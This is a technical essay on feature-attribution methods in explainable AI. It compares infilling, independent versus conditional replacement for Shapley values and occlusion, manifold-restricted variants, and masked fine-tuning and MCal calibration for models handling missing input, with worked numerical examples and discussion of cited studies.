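Swapping one infiller for another can show whether the choice of infiller affects the results. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removes objects from scenes with a diffusion-based editor, Nano Banana 2, to study which objects matter most when people and vision-language models describe a scene. When the researchers repeated the removals with a GAN-based infiller, the main findings held: the models depended more than people did on an object's size and central position, and less on whether it was a person. The result is therefore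 unlikely to come from the peculiarities of one infiller, though it could come from a tendency that both share.

*Inpainting Insights* (2026) updates Agarwal and Nguyen's version of LIME by replacing DeepFill with a newer infiller, LaMa, and adding a setting that enlarges each mask. A larger mask can cover the edge of an object, which an infiller might otherwise use to rebuild the object.

### The husky in the snow

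Better infillers reduce strange artefacts, but an objection in *Back to the Baseline* still applies to them. Its example, adapted from Ribeiro and colleagues, is a classifier that recognises a husky only by the snow around it. A correct heat map ranks the snow first, so the experimenter removes the snow. The infiller then fills the gap with more snow, because the rest of the image shows a husky and some remaining snow. The prediction stays the same, so the snow appears not to matter. If the experimenter removes the dog instead, the infiller also paints snow there, which adds to the evidence the classifier uses.

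Suppose that the classifier gives "husky" 0.9 with snow in view and 0.1 without it, and that the infiller restores the snow with probability $q$. The score of the snow is then

$$0.9 - \bigl(0.9\,q + 0.1\,(1 - q)\bigr) = 0.8\,(1 - q)$$

The snow scores 0.4 with $q = 0.5$ and 0.04 with $q = 0.95$. The classifier is the same in both cases, and its output would fall by 0.8 if the snow really disappeared.

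*Back to the Baseline* concludes that a replacement should not depend on the picture. It gives an illustrative example in which a diffusion model produces nearly the same reconstruction under a random mask and a structured one, so a deletion test would rate two quite different heat maps as equal. None of the 11 replacements that the paper measures is an infiller, so it does not show how often this happens with real classifiers.

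Defenders of conditional filling can reply, along the lines of Zintgraf and colleagues, that if someone can restore the snow from the rest of the picture, the removed snow added no information and should get a low score. The snow is redundant in the same way as a pixel between two identical neighbours.

This reply is correct that the information is redundant, but the classifier may be unable to use the redundancy. The earlier credit model reads income from its dollar column and does not use the euro column. An infiller can recover the dollars exactly from the euros, a conversion the model never does, so the dollar column scores zero, as it did with retraining. Similarly, the husky classifier does not use the dog, but the infiller uses it to fill in the snow.

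Removing more of the input at once helps in some cases. If both income columns are missing, the infiller can no longer recover the amount, and the pair gets the credit. Sharing that credit by Shapley's rule then gives part of it to the euro column, which the model never uses. If all the snow is missing, the infiller must fill the gap from the dog alone, and $q$ should fall towards the share of huskies photographed in snow. That share may still be high for a breed that people photograph mostly in winter.

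Even a perfect infiller would not solve the problem. Most ImageNet photographs show their subject near the middle, so when the middle is missing, an animal is often the most likely content, and draws from the true distribution would frequently put one back. DeepFill removes birds as well as it does partly because it paints background instead, which is useful for deleting objects but is not what the formula specifies.

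Whether an infiller restores a cue that the experimenter removed depends on what surrounds the cue. A hospital's label in the corner of a scan is surrounded by black, so an infiller will usually paint the corner black, and the test will reveal the classifier's reliance on the label. Snow, water and sky extend beyond almost any mask, so the infiller is likely to put them back. The experimenter can check for this by inspecting the fills. If nine out of ten contain snow, a low score for the snow is no evidence that the classifier ignores it.

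## Drawing replacements without regard to the rest

In the husky example, the snow got a low score because the infiller kept restoring it. Independent replacement avoids this by filling the gap from another photograph, chosen without regard to the rest of the picture. If one photograph in twenty has snow in that region, the chance of restoring the snow is 0.05, and the formula from the husky example gives the snow a score of 0.76.

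The drawback is that the replacement may not match the rest of the input, as when a husky ends up with a piece of a kitchen behind it. Researchers have debated this trade-off mostly for tabular data and Shapley values, where the calculation has to fill in many different groups of missing features.

### Observing a value and setting it

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend independent replacement on causal grounds. A program's inputs cause its output, however the things they describe are causally related. For example, a disease causes a patient's symptom, but in a diagnosis program the symptom entered causes the diagnosis. Janzing and colleagues therefore distinguish an object's true features from the numbers entered into the program. The two normally agree, but an experimenter can enter a different number without changing the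 object.

Their argument depends on the difference between observing a value and setting it. In their diagram, a hidden common cause $Z$ influences three inputs, and the inputs determine the output $Y$:

$$Z \to X_1, X_2, X_3 \qquad\qquad X_1, X_2, X_3 \to Y$$

Suppose that $Z$ is the season, that the inputs are temperature, daylight and humidity, and that the program predicts how many bicycles people will rent. Someone who reads 30 degrees on a thermometer also learns that the days are probably long, so the expected output given this reading reflects the daylight as well:

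$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_1 = x_1] = \int f(x_1, x_2, x_3)\; p(x_2, x_3 \mid x_1)\; dx_2\, dx_3$$

Someone who holds a lighter under the thermometer until it shows 30 degrees learns nothing about the daylight. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes such an intervention as "do":

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_1 = x_1)] = \int f(x_1, x_2, x_3)\; p(x_2, x_3)\; dx_2\, dx_3$$

Daylight and humidity still vary together as they usually do, but they no longer depend on the thermometer.

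Janzing and colleagues argue that keeping a feature in a Shapley calculation means setting that input, so values for the removed features should be drawn from their joint distribution without conditioning on the kept values.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional replacement and used independent draws as an approximation, because conditional distributions are hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues think independent draws are the right definition, and that attempts to improve SHAP with better conditional draws are misguided.

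### Two inputs that are always equal

Their simplest example has two inputs that are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 half the time. The program returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$$

Take the record (1, 1), and let $v(S)$ be the average output when only the inputs in $S$ are known. It is 0.5 if neither input is known, and 1 if $x_1$ is known. The two rules disagree only when $x_2$ alone is known. Conditional replacement infers that $x_1$ must also be 1, so $v(\{2\}) = 1$. Independent replacement still draws $x_1$ as 0 or 1, so $v(\{2\}) = 0.5$. Averaging over the two orders in which the inputs can return gives

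$$\text{conditional:}\quad \phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\bigr] = 0.25, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\bigr] = 0.25$$

$$\text{independent:}\quad \phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 0.5)\bigr] = 0.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl[(0.5 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\bigr] = 0$$

Conditional replacement gives half the credit to an input that the program never reads. Occlusion gives an even stranger result:

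| Method | Replacement | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value | Independent | 0.5 | 0 |
| Occlusion | Conditional | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | Independent | 0.5 | 0 |

With conditional draws, even $x_1$ scores 0, although it is the only input the program uses. The remaining $x_2$ determines $x_1$, so every draw restores the original value, just as the infiller could recover the dollar column from the euro column. Independent draws set $x_1$ to 0 half the time, so the average output falls from 1 to 0.5.

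Janzing and colleagues also ran a numerical test. They repeatedly picked four features from a set of smartphone activity recordings and fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three. They took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the average. Shapley values with independent draws came closer to this than those with conditional draws. But for a linear model, independent replacement gives exactly this contribution by definition, so the test can show how far apart the two rules are but not which is right.

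### Combinations that never occur

Independent replacement has to run the program on (0, 1) to score $x_1$, but that combination never occurs in the data. This is harmless if we know the formula. A trained model, however, has never been fitted to (0, 1), so its output there is an incidental result of training on other inputs.

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows how independent replacement can distort a related measure, permutation importance. This is the amount by which a model's predictions worsen when one column of a table is shuffled, so it applies independent replacement to a whole dataset. If the table contains sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column makes men as likely as women to be listed as pregnant, and the model is then evaluated on those rows.

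In one simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The features $x_1$ to $x_5$ all had a weight of 1, but $x_1$ and $x_2$ were strongly correlated, with a correlation parameter of 0.9. With 2,000 records, this pair ranked above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ in random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The order was correct in linear regression. The error therefore requires both correlated features and a model flexible enough to make odd predictions where it has no data.

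In a smaller simulation with a random forest, the outcome depends only on $x_1$, but $x_2$ is correlated with $x_1$, so the training points lie along a diagonal. A tree can only return averages of outcomes from its training data. In the empty corner where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low, some trees average the outcomes of points with high $x_1$ and others those of points with low $x_2$. The forest's prediction there therefore depends on $x_2$, so shuffling $x_2$ makes it look important. Neural networks have a different problem. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them and found that the outputs varied more from network to network farther from the diagonal.

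Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional draws or retraining the model. Both methods lower the scores of correlated features, because one such feature can stand in for another. On real records of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked among the important features under ordinary shuffling but ranked low when they retrained the forest after shuffling, presumably because other columns carry much of the same information.

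These are clearly errors about the outcome, which does not depend on $x_2$ in the smaller simulation. It is less clear that they are errors about the model, because the forest does respond to $x_2$ in the empty corner, and shuffling reveals that response. The objection has to be that this response is of no interest, because no real record falls in that corner.

### An outlier detector that flags the replacements

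In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue that explanations should only use inputs on the data manifold, the region of possible inputs where real ones lie. One of their pictures shows the result of keeping some pixels of a handwritten digit and drawing the others independently from different digits, which is a speckled image that no one would have written.

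Frye and colleagues also built a test with a known answer. Each record has 20 features, which in a normal record are all close to 0 or all close to 1. In the 1% of records that are outliers, the first five features are close to the other number. An isolation forest, a method for detecting unusual records, classified every record correctly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless the first five features got the five highest scores. With independent draws, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when the features had hardly any noise, and two-thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Conditional draws led to far fewer wrong explanations.

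For example, an outlier might have five 0s and fifteen 1s. If the calculation replaces the five 0s with values from another record, it gets 0s again about half the time, and the result is still an outlier. If it replaces some of the 1s instead, half the draws are 0s, which also looks unusual. Conditional draws would nearly always replace the five 0s with 1s, because the other fifteen features are 1s.

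Frye and colleagues describe this as uncontrolled behaviour outside the data, but the forest seems to be working correctly when it flags a record that mixes 0s and 1s, since such a record is an outlier. However, the replacement created that mixture. Replacement can therefore introduce evidence in a table even when every value is drawn from real data.

Their heat maps for handwritten digits are less convincing. The pen strokes are clearly visible in the maps from conditional draws, while the maps from independent draws are diffuse. But a map can trace a digit neatly without providing any information about the network, as the edge detector showed earlier.

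Frye and colleagues add that someone can deliberately make attributions based on unrealistic inputs misleading.

Conditional replacement always gives the same explanation for two models that agree on every realistic input. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in realistic data, a program that returns $x_1$ agrees with one that returns $\frac12 x_1 + \frac12 x_2$. Conditional Shapley values are 0.25 for each input in both programs. With independent draws, the values are 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ in the first program, and 0.25 for each input in the second.

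Frye and colleagues count the agreement as an advantage, since the programs give the same outputs on all the data. But suppose that the inputs come from two sensors, and the one that supplies $x_1$ fails and reports 0 instead of 1. One program's output falls to 0, and the other's falls to 0.5. An engineer could have learned from the independent scores, but not from the conditional ones, which program depends more on that sensor.

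### True to the model or true to the data?

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right rule depends on the purpose. They recommend independent replacement, which is "true to the model", for finding out how a particular model works, and conditional replacement, which is "true to the data", for learning about the process behind the data. If the features are independent of each other, the two rules give the same scores.

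To illustrate the difference between independent and conditional replacement, Chen and colleagues used health survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index, so independent replacement gives that feature a score of zero. Conditional replacement gives it some credit because it is correlated with features the model does use. Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional scores could help detect bias. If a lender leaves a protected attribute out of a model but other inputs act as proxies for it, conditional scores can reveal the indirect dependence.

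For the "true to the model" case, they trained a model on loan data and used each rule to rank an applicant's features. They then set the features to their average values one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and recorded how the predicted log-odds of default changed. The predicted risk fell much faster with the independent ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because for their logistic regression model, on the log-odds scale, the independent score is again the coefficient times the distance from the average, which is exactly how much the log-odds fall when that feature is set to its average. The test illustrates well what the score means, but it is weak evidence about what an applicant can do to lower the risk, since a real change in income would probably change other features too.

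The "true to the data" case used gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues simulated drug response by summing the activity of 40 genes, chosen from 1,000, and adding noise. They then fitted a Lasso model, a form of linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by their conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by independent scores, because the conditional scores also assign importance to genes that the Lasso dropped.

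Chen and colleagues also fitted an Elastic Net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, and used independent scores. This did about as well as the conditional calculation, which took six hours to prepare on a laptop, whereas the Elastic Net took seconds to fit. If the aim is to learn about the data, choosing a more suitable model may therefore be better than changing the replacement rule.

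Frye and colleagues provide more direct evidence that conditional Shapley values describe the data. If a model's probabilities are all correct, its average output under conditional replacement is the true probability of the class given the features that remain:

$$v(S) = p(y \mid x_S)$$

They checked this on a survey of drug use, with a random forest that predicts whether someone has taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results matched the conditional Shapley values of the original forest. This is a strong result for studying drug use but a warning for studying the forest, because retraining measures the information available in the data rather than what a given model relies on.

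Researchers still disagree despite Chen and colleagues' division. Sarpong and Commey describe independent replacement as the natural choice for debugging, but report that Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management. A risk manager, like someone debugging, usually wants to explain a particular model. Aas and colleagues object that independent draws test the model where there are no data and can give correlated features implausibly large scores.

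### Keeping only the plausible draws

Two of the three researchers behind the 2019 causal argument later helped to develop a compromise. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, still draw the removed features independently, but ignore any draw that produces an implausible input:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in \mathcal{Z}\bigr]$$

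$\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of plausible inputs. In practice, it contains the inputs that a second classifier, trained to separate realistic inputs from unrealistic ones, labels as realistic.

This idea has a limit, because filtering the draws by whether they fit the kept values takes those values into account. With the duplicated inputs, if $x_2$ is 1, the only plausible value for $x_1$ is 1, so the method discards every other draw. It then gives each input 0.25, as conditional replacement does.

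With weaker dependence, the result varies with how strict the filter is. Suppose the two inputs agree in 90% of records. At (1, 1), conditional replacement gives $x_1$ a score of 0.3 and $x_2$ a score of 0.2. The compromise gives them 0.5 and 0 if the filter accepts records in which the inputs differ, and 0.25 each if it rejects them. Taufiq and colleagues report that their scores are much less sensitive to the distribution of the data than conditional ones. That should hold as long as the filter removes only a small share of the draws.

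*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes weighting the inputs instead of filtering them. It multiplies the model's output by the probability density of the filled-in input, so unlikely combinations count for little. Taufiq and colleagues object that this explains the product and not the model. In their counterexample, the two inputs are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, and the model uses only $x_1$:

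$$f(x) = e^{x_1^2/2}, \qquad f(x)\,p(x) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-x_2^2/2}$$

The density cancels $x_1$ completely. All the credit goes to $x_2$, which the model ignores.

### What does a score of zero mean?

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) approach the dispute by asking what it means for a feature to be irrelevant. They distinguish several answers, which can differ widely for the program that returns $x_1$ if the real outcome always equals both inputs.

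| Sense of "irrelevant" | Is $x_1$ irrelevant? | Is $x_2$ irrelevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Functional: changing this input alone never changes the output | No | Yes |
| Marginal: the feature carries no information about the outcome | No | No |
| Conditional: it adds nothing to what the other features tell us | Yes | Yes |
| Risk-based: the best model of the chosen type predicts as well without it | Yes | Yes |
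| Causal: changing the feature in the world would not change the outcome | Unknown | Unknown |

The occlusion scores for this program now look less contradictory. Independent draws gave 0.5 and 0, matching the functional sense, and conditional draws gave 0 and 0, matching the conditional sense. The conditional Shapley values of 0.25 each are harder to match to either sense. As Raskutti and colleagues point out, a Shapley value averages over groups of known features, so a feature can get credit for what it adds when its duplicate is missing, even if it adds nothing once everything else is known.

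Under independent replacement, an input that the program ignores always scores zero, but so can an input that the program uses. In a linear model, for example, any feature at its average scores zero, which is the same blind spot that constant references have. In a Shapley value, positive and negative effects in different groups can also cancel, though Raskutti and colleagues do not claim that this happens often.

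They advise comparing methods in a benchmark only if all are meant to measure relevance in the same sense. By that standard, neither the linear models of Janzing and colleagues nor the loan test of Chen and colleagues can show which rule is better, because both tests measure success in the functional sense.

Neither rule is enough, on its own, to identify causes in the world. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a nonzero average effect of changing a model's input identifies a direct cause only under strict conditions. Among other things, the model must have learned the probabilities exactly, no relevant variable can be missing, and no input can be a consequence of the outcome.

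Independent replacement is better suited to finding which inputs a model uses, because conditional replacement can credit an input that the model never reads and give no credit to the one it does read. Conditional replacement instead measures how much knowing an input's value changes the output we should expect from the model. It also requires conditional distributions, which *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) counts as a disadvantage because they are difficult to estimate.

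The remaining dispute is whether a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs belongs in an explanation of the model. The answer probably depends on why the inputs are unrealistic. A hospital would submit the record of a pregnant man, Hooker and Mentch's example, only through a typing error, so the model's answer hardly matters. A husky on grass may be just as rare in the training photographs, but anyone can photograph one, and a developer would want to know in advance that the classifier will get it wrong.

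## Making the model able to work with missing parts

The approaches so far are attempts to find the least harmful content to put in the gap without changing the model. The alternative is to train the model to treat the gap as missing input, as Jain and colleagues did when they retrained a ResNet on partly blacked-out pictures. If the training works, the replacement no longer has to look like a plausible background.

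Much of the work on this idea uses text classifiers. These models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and some have a mask token that stands for a hidden word.

### Why an unfamiliar replacement is a problem

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that if replacing a word changes a trained model's output, the replacement caused the change. For a single trained model, they therefore reject the common objection that when a prediction gets worse, nobody can tell whether the model lost information or just received an unusual input. The output might have been different if the model had trained on such inputs, but that would have been a different model.

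Their own objection starts from the suggestion that people expect an explanation to reflect how the model has learned to use words as evidence. If the training data never contained the replacement, the model can't have learned from the data how to respond to it. Its response then depends largely on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, and on the model's prior, the tendencies that come from its designers' choices. Hase and colleagues call an explanation based on that response "socially misaligned", a term they take from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, because it communicates a different kind of information from what people expect.

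Their example is a classifier that judges whether single words are positive or negative, made by fine-tuning BERT, a language model from 2018, on a sentiment dictionary (training it further on those entries). Replacing the only word with the mask token always gives the same input, so every occlusion score compares a word's output with the output for the mask token alone. The dictionary has no entry for that token.

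Suppose one such classifier gives "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, "fine" 0.70 and the mask token 0.50. The occlusion scores are 0.45 for "superb" and 0.20 for "fine". A second classifier, trained from another random seed, gives the two words the same probabilities but the mask token 0.80. The scores are now 0.15 and −0.10, so "fine" appears to count against a positive judgement, even though the two classifiers differ only in the probability they give the mask token.

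In this example the seed shifts every score by the same amount, so the ranking of the words stays the same. In a longer text the mask token appears next to other words, and the ranking can change too.

The argument depends on a claim about people's expectations that Hase and colleagues do not test. They acknowledge that the seed also affects predictions on ordinary inputs, and a developer would want an explanation to reflect that. But the seed has a much larger effect on the response to an unfamiliar token, because no data correct that response.

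### Training on texts with most words missing

Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a copy of every text in a training batch. The copy has the same label but only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. The model trains on both versions.

This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. The largest drop was from 58.8% to 57.4%, on questions about medical evidence, and accuracy barely changed on a fact-checking dataset.

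Hase and colleagues also compared five ways to remove words, using BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. They fine-tuned ten copies of each on two tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how far accuracy fell.

| Method | What happens to a removed token |
|---|---|
| Attention mask | It gets no weight in self-attention, and the other tokens keep their positions |
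| Mask token | The special token takes its place |
| Slicing out | The program deletes it and closes the gap |
| Zero vector | Zeros take the place of the numbers that represent it |
| Marginalising | A language model proposes likely words, and the program averages over the predictions |

The attention mask and the mask token did best with ordinary models. The zero vector was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token, and marginalising was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. The mask token probably did well partly because BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in mask tokens during their original training.

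The poor result for marginalising is partly due to how it was tested. For each text, the other four methods took a majority vote over ten random selections of removed tokens, while marginalising, which is much slower, used only one selection. With 80% of the tokens removed, ten selections together leave about 89% of the tokens visible at least once, so the vote gave the other methods a considerable advantage.

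In tests by Hase and colleagues, Counterfactual Training mattered more than the choice of replacement method. It raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the methods they tried it with, which didn't include marginalising because it was too slow. They treat accuracy as a sign that the inputs have become familiar to the model. Their argument also implies that explanations should depend less on the random seed after this training, but accuracy is only indirect evidence of that, and they say they can't guarantee that the seed's influence disappears.

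Other evidence also suggests that ordinary models respond strangely to fragments. For the task with sentence pairs, Hase and colleagues tried many random selections of tokens to keep and picked the ones that left the model most confident in its original prediction. On average, the best fragments made the ordinary models 1.5 points more confident than the complete text did, and the retrained models 15.4 points less confident. If a small drop in confidence indicates a good explanation, the ordinary models look easier to explain. Hase and colleagues argue that this is no reason to prefer those models, because it results from accidental behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

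### Making every amount of masking familiar

Counterfactual Training always removes at least half of a text, whereas ordinary occlusion removes one token at a time, which is 4% of a 25-token sentence. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) leave half of each training batch intact and mask the texts in the other half, choosing a separate masking rate between 0 and 100% of the tokens for each text.

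They tested this "masked fine-tuning" with RoBERTa on 16 datasets and report no loss of performance on complete texts. The intact half of the batch is essential, because models trained only on masked texts did worse and often failed to converge. Even with masked fine-tuning, the larger RoBERTa sometimes failed to converge on two artificial question-answering datasets.

A useful check is to mask every token in a text. Only the text's length remains, so a model should do at least as well as a baseline that always guesses the most common class. Ordinary fine-tuned models did worse than this baseline, while models fine-tuned with masking matched it.

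Madsen and colleagues also compared the network's internal activations for masked test texts with those for validation texts masked at random. They masked the test texts in the order given by each attribution method, because such masks could be unusual even for a model trained on random ones. A statistical test then gave the probability of a deviation at least as large as the observed one if both sets of activations came from the same distribution. The masked test texts passed consistently only after masked fine-tuning. Passing means that the test found no difference, which does not prove that the inputs are familiar to the model.

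They then tested which attributions identify the important tokens. They masked the highest-ranked tokens, recomputed the attributions for the rest, and repeated this until no tokens were left. The figures below give the area between the resulting performance curve and the curve for random masking, as a percentage, and higher is better. Signed scores separate tokens that support a prediction from tokens that oppose it, and unsigned scores ignore this distinction.

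| Attribution | Film reviews, signed | Film reviews, unsigned | Artificial stories, signed | Artificial stories, unsigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one token at a time | 51.6 | 16.6 | 40.2 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 | 40.3 | 29.1 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that occlusion-based methods are consistently the most faithful. Their results show this clearly for film reviews, but much less clearly when the attribution scores have no signs, and on the artificial stories there is practically no difference between methods. The highest score on both datasets came from a search for the most damaging order of masking. The test also favours occlusion because it removes tokens in the same way. Nobody can say how much masked fine-tuning improved the explanations, because the same test on an ordinary model would use unfamiliar inputs, making it invalid by the researchers'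 own standard.

The method builds on models that already have a mask token. Language models that generate text from left to right usually have none, and Madsen and colleagues leave such models for future work.

### A second model for incomplete inputs

If retraining the original model is impossible or undesirable, one can train a second model to imitate it on incomplete inputs. Researchers call this a surrogate. Frye and colleagues train one by taking a complete record $x$, hiding some of its features, and penalising the squared difference between the original's output for the complete record and the surrogate's output $g$ for the visible part $x_S$:

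$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\bigl[(f(x) - g(x_S))^2\bigr]$$

Suppose that two equally common records look the same once a feature is hidden, and that the original model gives 0.9 for one and 0.3 for the other. The surrogate has to give both the same answer. Answering 0.9 costs an average squared error of 0.18, while 0.6 costs only 0.09, which is the minimum. In general the best surrogate returns the original's average output over all the records that share the visible part:

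$$g(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x') \mid x'_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Using a surrogate amounts to conditional replacement without an infiller. The original model runs only on complete, real records, so replacement values can't add evidence to its outputs. But the surrogate's errors carry over into the attributions, and an input that the original model ignores can again get credit because it duplicates one that the model uses.

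How a surrogate handles missing values depends on its training target, so whoever trains one still has to choose a rule for those values. For example, Taufiq and colleagues describe a surrogate trained on the original model's outputs for independent draws, filtered for plausibility. It approximates their compromise between the two rules.

The surrogate's input must also show which features are missing. *FastSHAP* (2021), a method for estimating Shapley values in real time, uses a surrogate by default and marks missing features with a value that never occurs in the data. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* proposes a network that receives zeros for the missing features and a list of which ones are missing. The list lets the network distinguish a person with no capital gains from one whose capital gains are unknown.

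### Correcting the outputs of a frozen model

Shailesh Sridhar, Anton Xue and Eric Wong propose a much smaller change in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. Their method, MCal, leaves the original network untouched and corrects its class scores. It is meant for cases like their brain scan, where black patches over irrelevant areas turned "tumour" into "healthy". If $z$ is the list of class scores for an incomplete input, the corrected scores are

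$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

The matrix $W$ can rescale and mix the scores, and $b$ adds a constant to each. Suppose a masked scan scores 2 for "healthy" and 1 for "tumour", which gives "tumour" a probability of 0.27. If black patches generally raise the "healthy" score, the correction might subtract 1.5 from it. The scores are then 0.5 and 1, and the probability of "tumour" rises to 0.62.

To find $W$ and $b$, the program masks many inputs and adjusts the two so that the corrected scores favour the class the network predicted for the complete input. The problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one, and fitting took at most five seconds. The brain scans have four classes, which leaves only 20 numbers to fit. With 1,000 classes there would be about a million, and the correction could memorise its training examples. The researchers recommend fitting a separate correction for each share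 of missing features, for instance one for 10% and another for 20%.

They evaluate the result using the measure of missingness bias described earlier, which is the divergence between how often the model predicts each class for masked inputs and for complete ones. The results below are for chest X-rays.

| Approach | Missingness bias |
|---|---|
| Black patches, unchanged model | 0.170 |
| Transformer that ignores the missing patches | 0.150 |
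| Patches in the average colour | 0.097 |
| Model retrained on masked inputs | 0.027 |
| MCal | 0.009 |

The transformer in the second row gives missing patches no attention, following Jain and colleagues, but this helped surprisingly little. MCal also beat retraining by a wide margin on breast cancer records, but retraining did best on brain scans.

Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial artefact of the outputs that can be corrected without compute-intensive retraining. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the MCal figures come from a set of corrections, one for each amount of masking, while the retraining figures come from a single model. In the paper's appendix, a single correction typically does worse than retraining.

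The divergence could also be low if the correction moved the wrong scans from "healthy" to "tumour". In the paper, accuracy improved at every level of masking and stayed comparable on complete inputs, which is some evidence against this.

The evidence that the correction improves explanations is weaker. With the correction, a model shown only the brain-scan regions that LIME and SHAP ranked highest came closer to its original confidence. But the correction is trained to make predictions on masked inputs match those on complete ones, so it would probably improve this result for a random ranking too. For a medical question put to GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model from 2024, the correction increased the weight that the explanation gave to "hematuria". That word is medically relevant, but the model may not have relied on it, and the researchers call for further tests.

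### What should the model predict when the evidence is gone?

All these methods use the answer for the complete input as the target for the incomplete one. That seems wrong if the missing part was the reason for the answer. A film review that calls the plot "thin but wonderful" is positive. Without "wonderful" it sounds negative, but it keeps its positive label in training.

Hase and colleagues answer that the model has to make a prediction from what it can see, and that the same visible words occur with different labels. If 60% of the reviews with a particular visible part are positive, cross-entropy, the usual training penalty, is on average

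$$-0.6 \ln g - 0.4 \ln(1 - g)$$

for a predicted probability $g$, and this is smallest at $g = 0.6$. No single label has to be right for its incomplete text, because training averages over them. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) likewise describes a model trained with missing features as approximating the probability of the label given the visible ones.

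The reply holds if the model has enough capacity and the masks used in training resemble those used in the explanation. Both conditions may fail for MCal. Its correction uses only the class scores, so it gives the same output for a scan with a visible tumour and one with a hidden tumour if their scores are the same.

Suppose a network gives "tumour" a probability of 0.38 for many randomly masked scans, 80% of which it classified as "tumour" when they were complete. Most of these scans still show part of the tumour, but the black patches have pushed the output towards "healthy". The correction therefore learns to turn 0.38 into 0.80. An experimenter then covers exactly the tumour in a scan that scored 0.95 when complete, and the network again returns 0.38. The tumour's occlusion score should be 0.57, but the correction raises the masked output to 0.80 even though the evidence for a tumour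 is gone, so the score is only 0.15.

Training on the masks that explanations use would address this. Hase and colleagues tried it to a limited extent, computing real explanations only during the last round of training. Doing so throughout could require up to 1,000 times as many model runs, and the explanations keep changing as the model learns. In some of these trials, the explanation scores were similar to those of ordinary models, which suggests that the extra training had not made the models as robust.

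The divergence is also a questionable target, because it can count a sensible answer of "healthy" as bias. If half of all complete scans are healthy and every patch is masked, a model that always guesses this most common class has a bias of

$$1 \times \ln \frac{1}{0.5} \approx 0.69$$

To reach zero, a model would have to vary its predictions without evidence. The measure counts only the top class, so the probabilities behind those guesses could be correct. Reducing the measure to zero is therefore not always an improvement.

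### Is it still the same model?

The main objection to all these methods is that they explain a different model from the one in question. How serious this is depends on which model people use afterwards.

Madsen and colleagues insist that the measured model and the deployed model must be the same. A developer who trains a classifier with masking and then deploys that classifier meets this requirement. Masking may well have changed which features the model relies on, as when the earlier credit model learns to use its euro column when the dollar column is missing. A low score for the dollar column then correctly describes the new model, which doesn't need that column, but it is little evidence about the model trained without masking.

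Retraining therefore doesn't help someone who has to explain a decision that a bank's model made last year. A surrogate at least learns from the bank model's answers, but only from its answers to complete, realistic records, so it can't show how that model would respond to a combination outside the data. The surrogate may also reach the same answers in a different way. Hase and colleagues raise a similar objection to a specialised model that other researchers trained to evaluate explanations, because the results may not apply to the model that does the task.

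MCal stays closest to the original, and for occlusion it is possible to work out how close. If one correction applies to both the complete and the masked input, the corrected occlusion score for region $r$, measured in class scores, is

$$\bigl(W f(x) + b\bigr) - \bigl(W f(x_{r \leftarrow b_0}) + b\bigr) = W\bigl(f(x) - f(x_{r \leftarrow b_0})\bigr)$$

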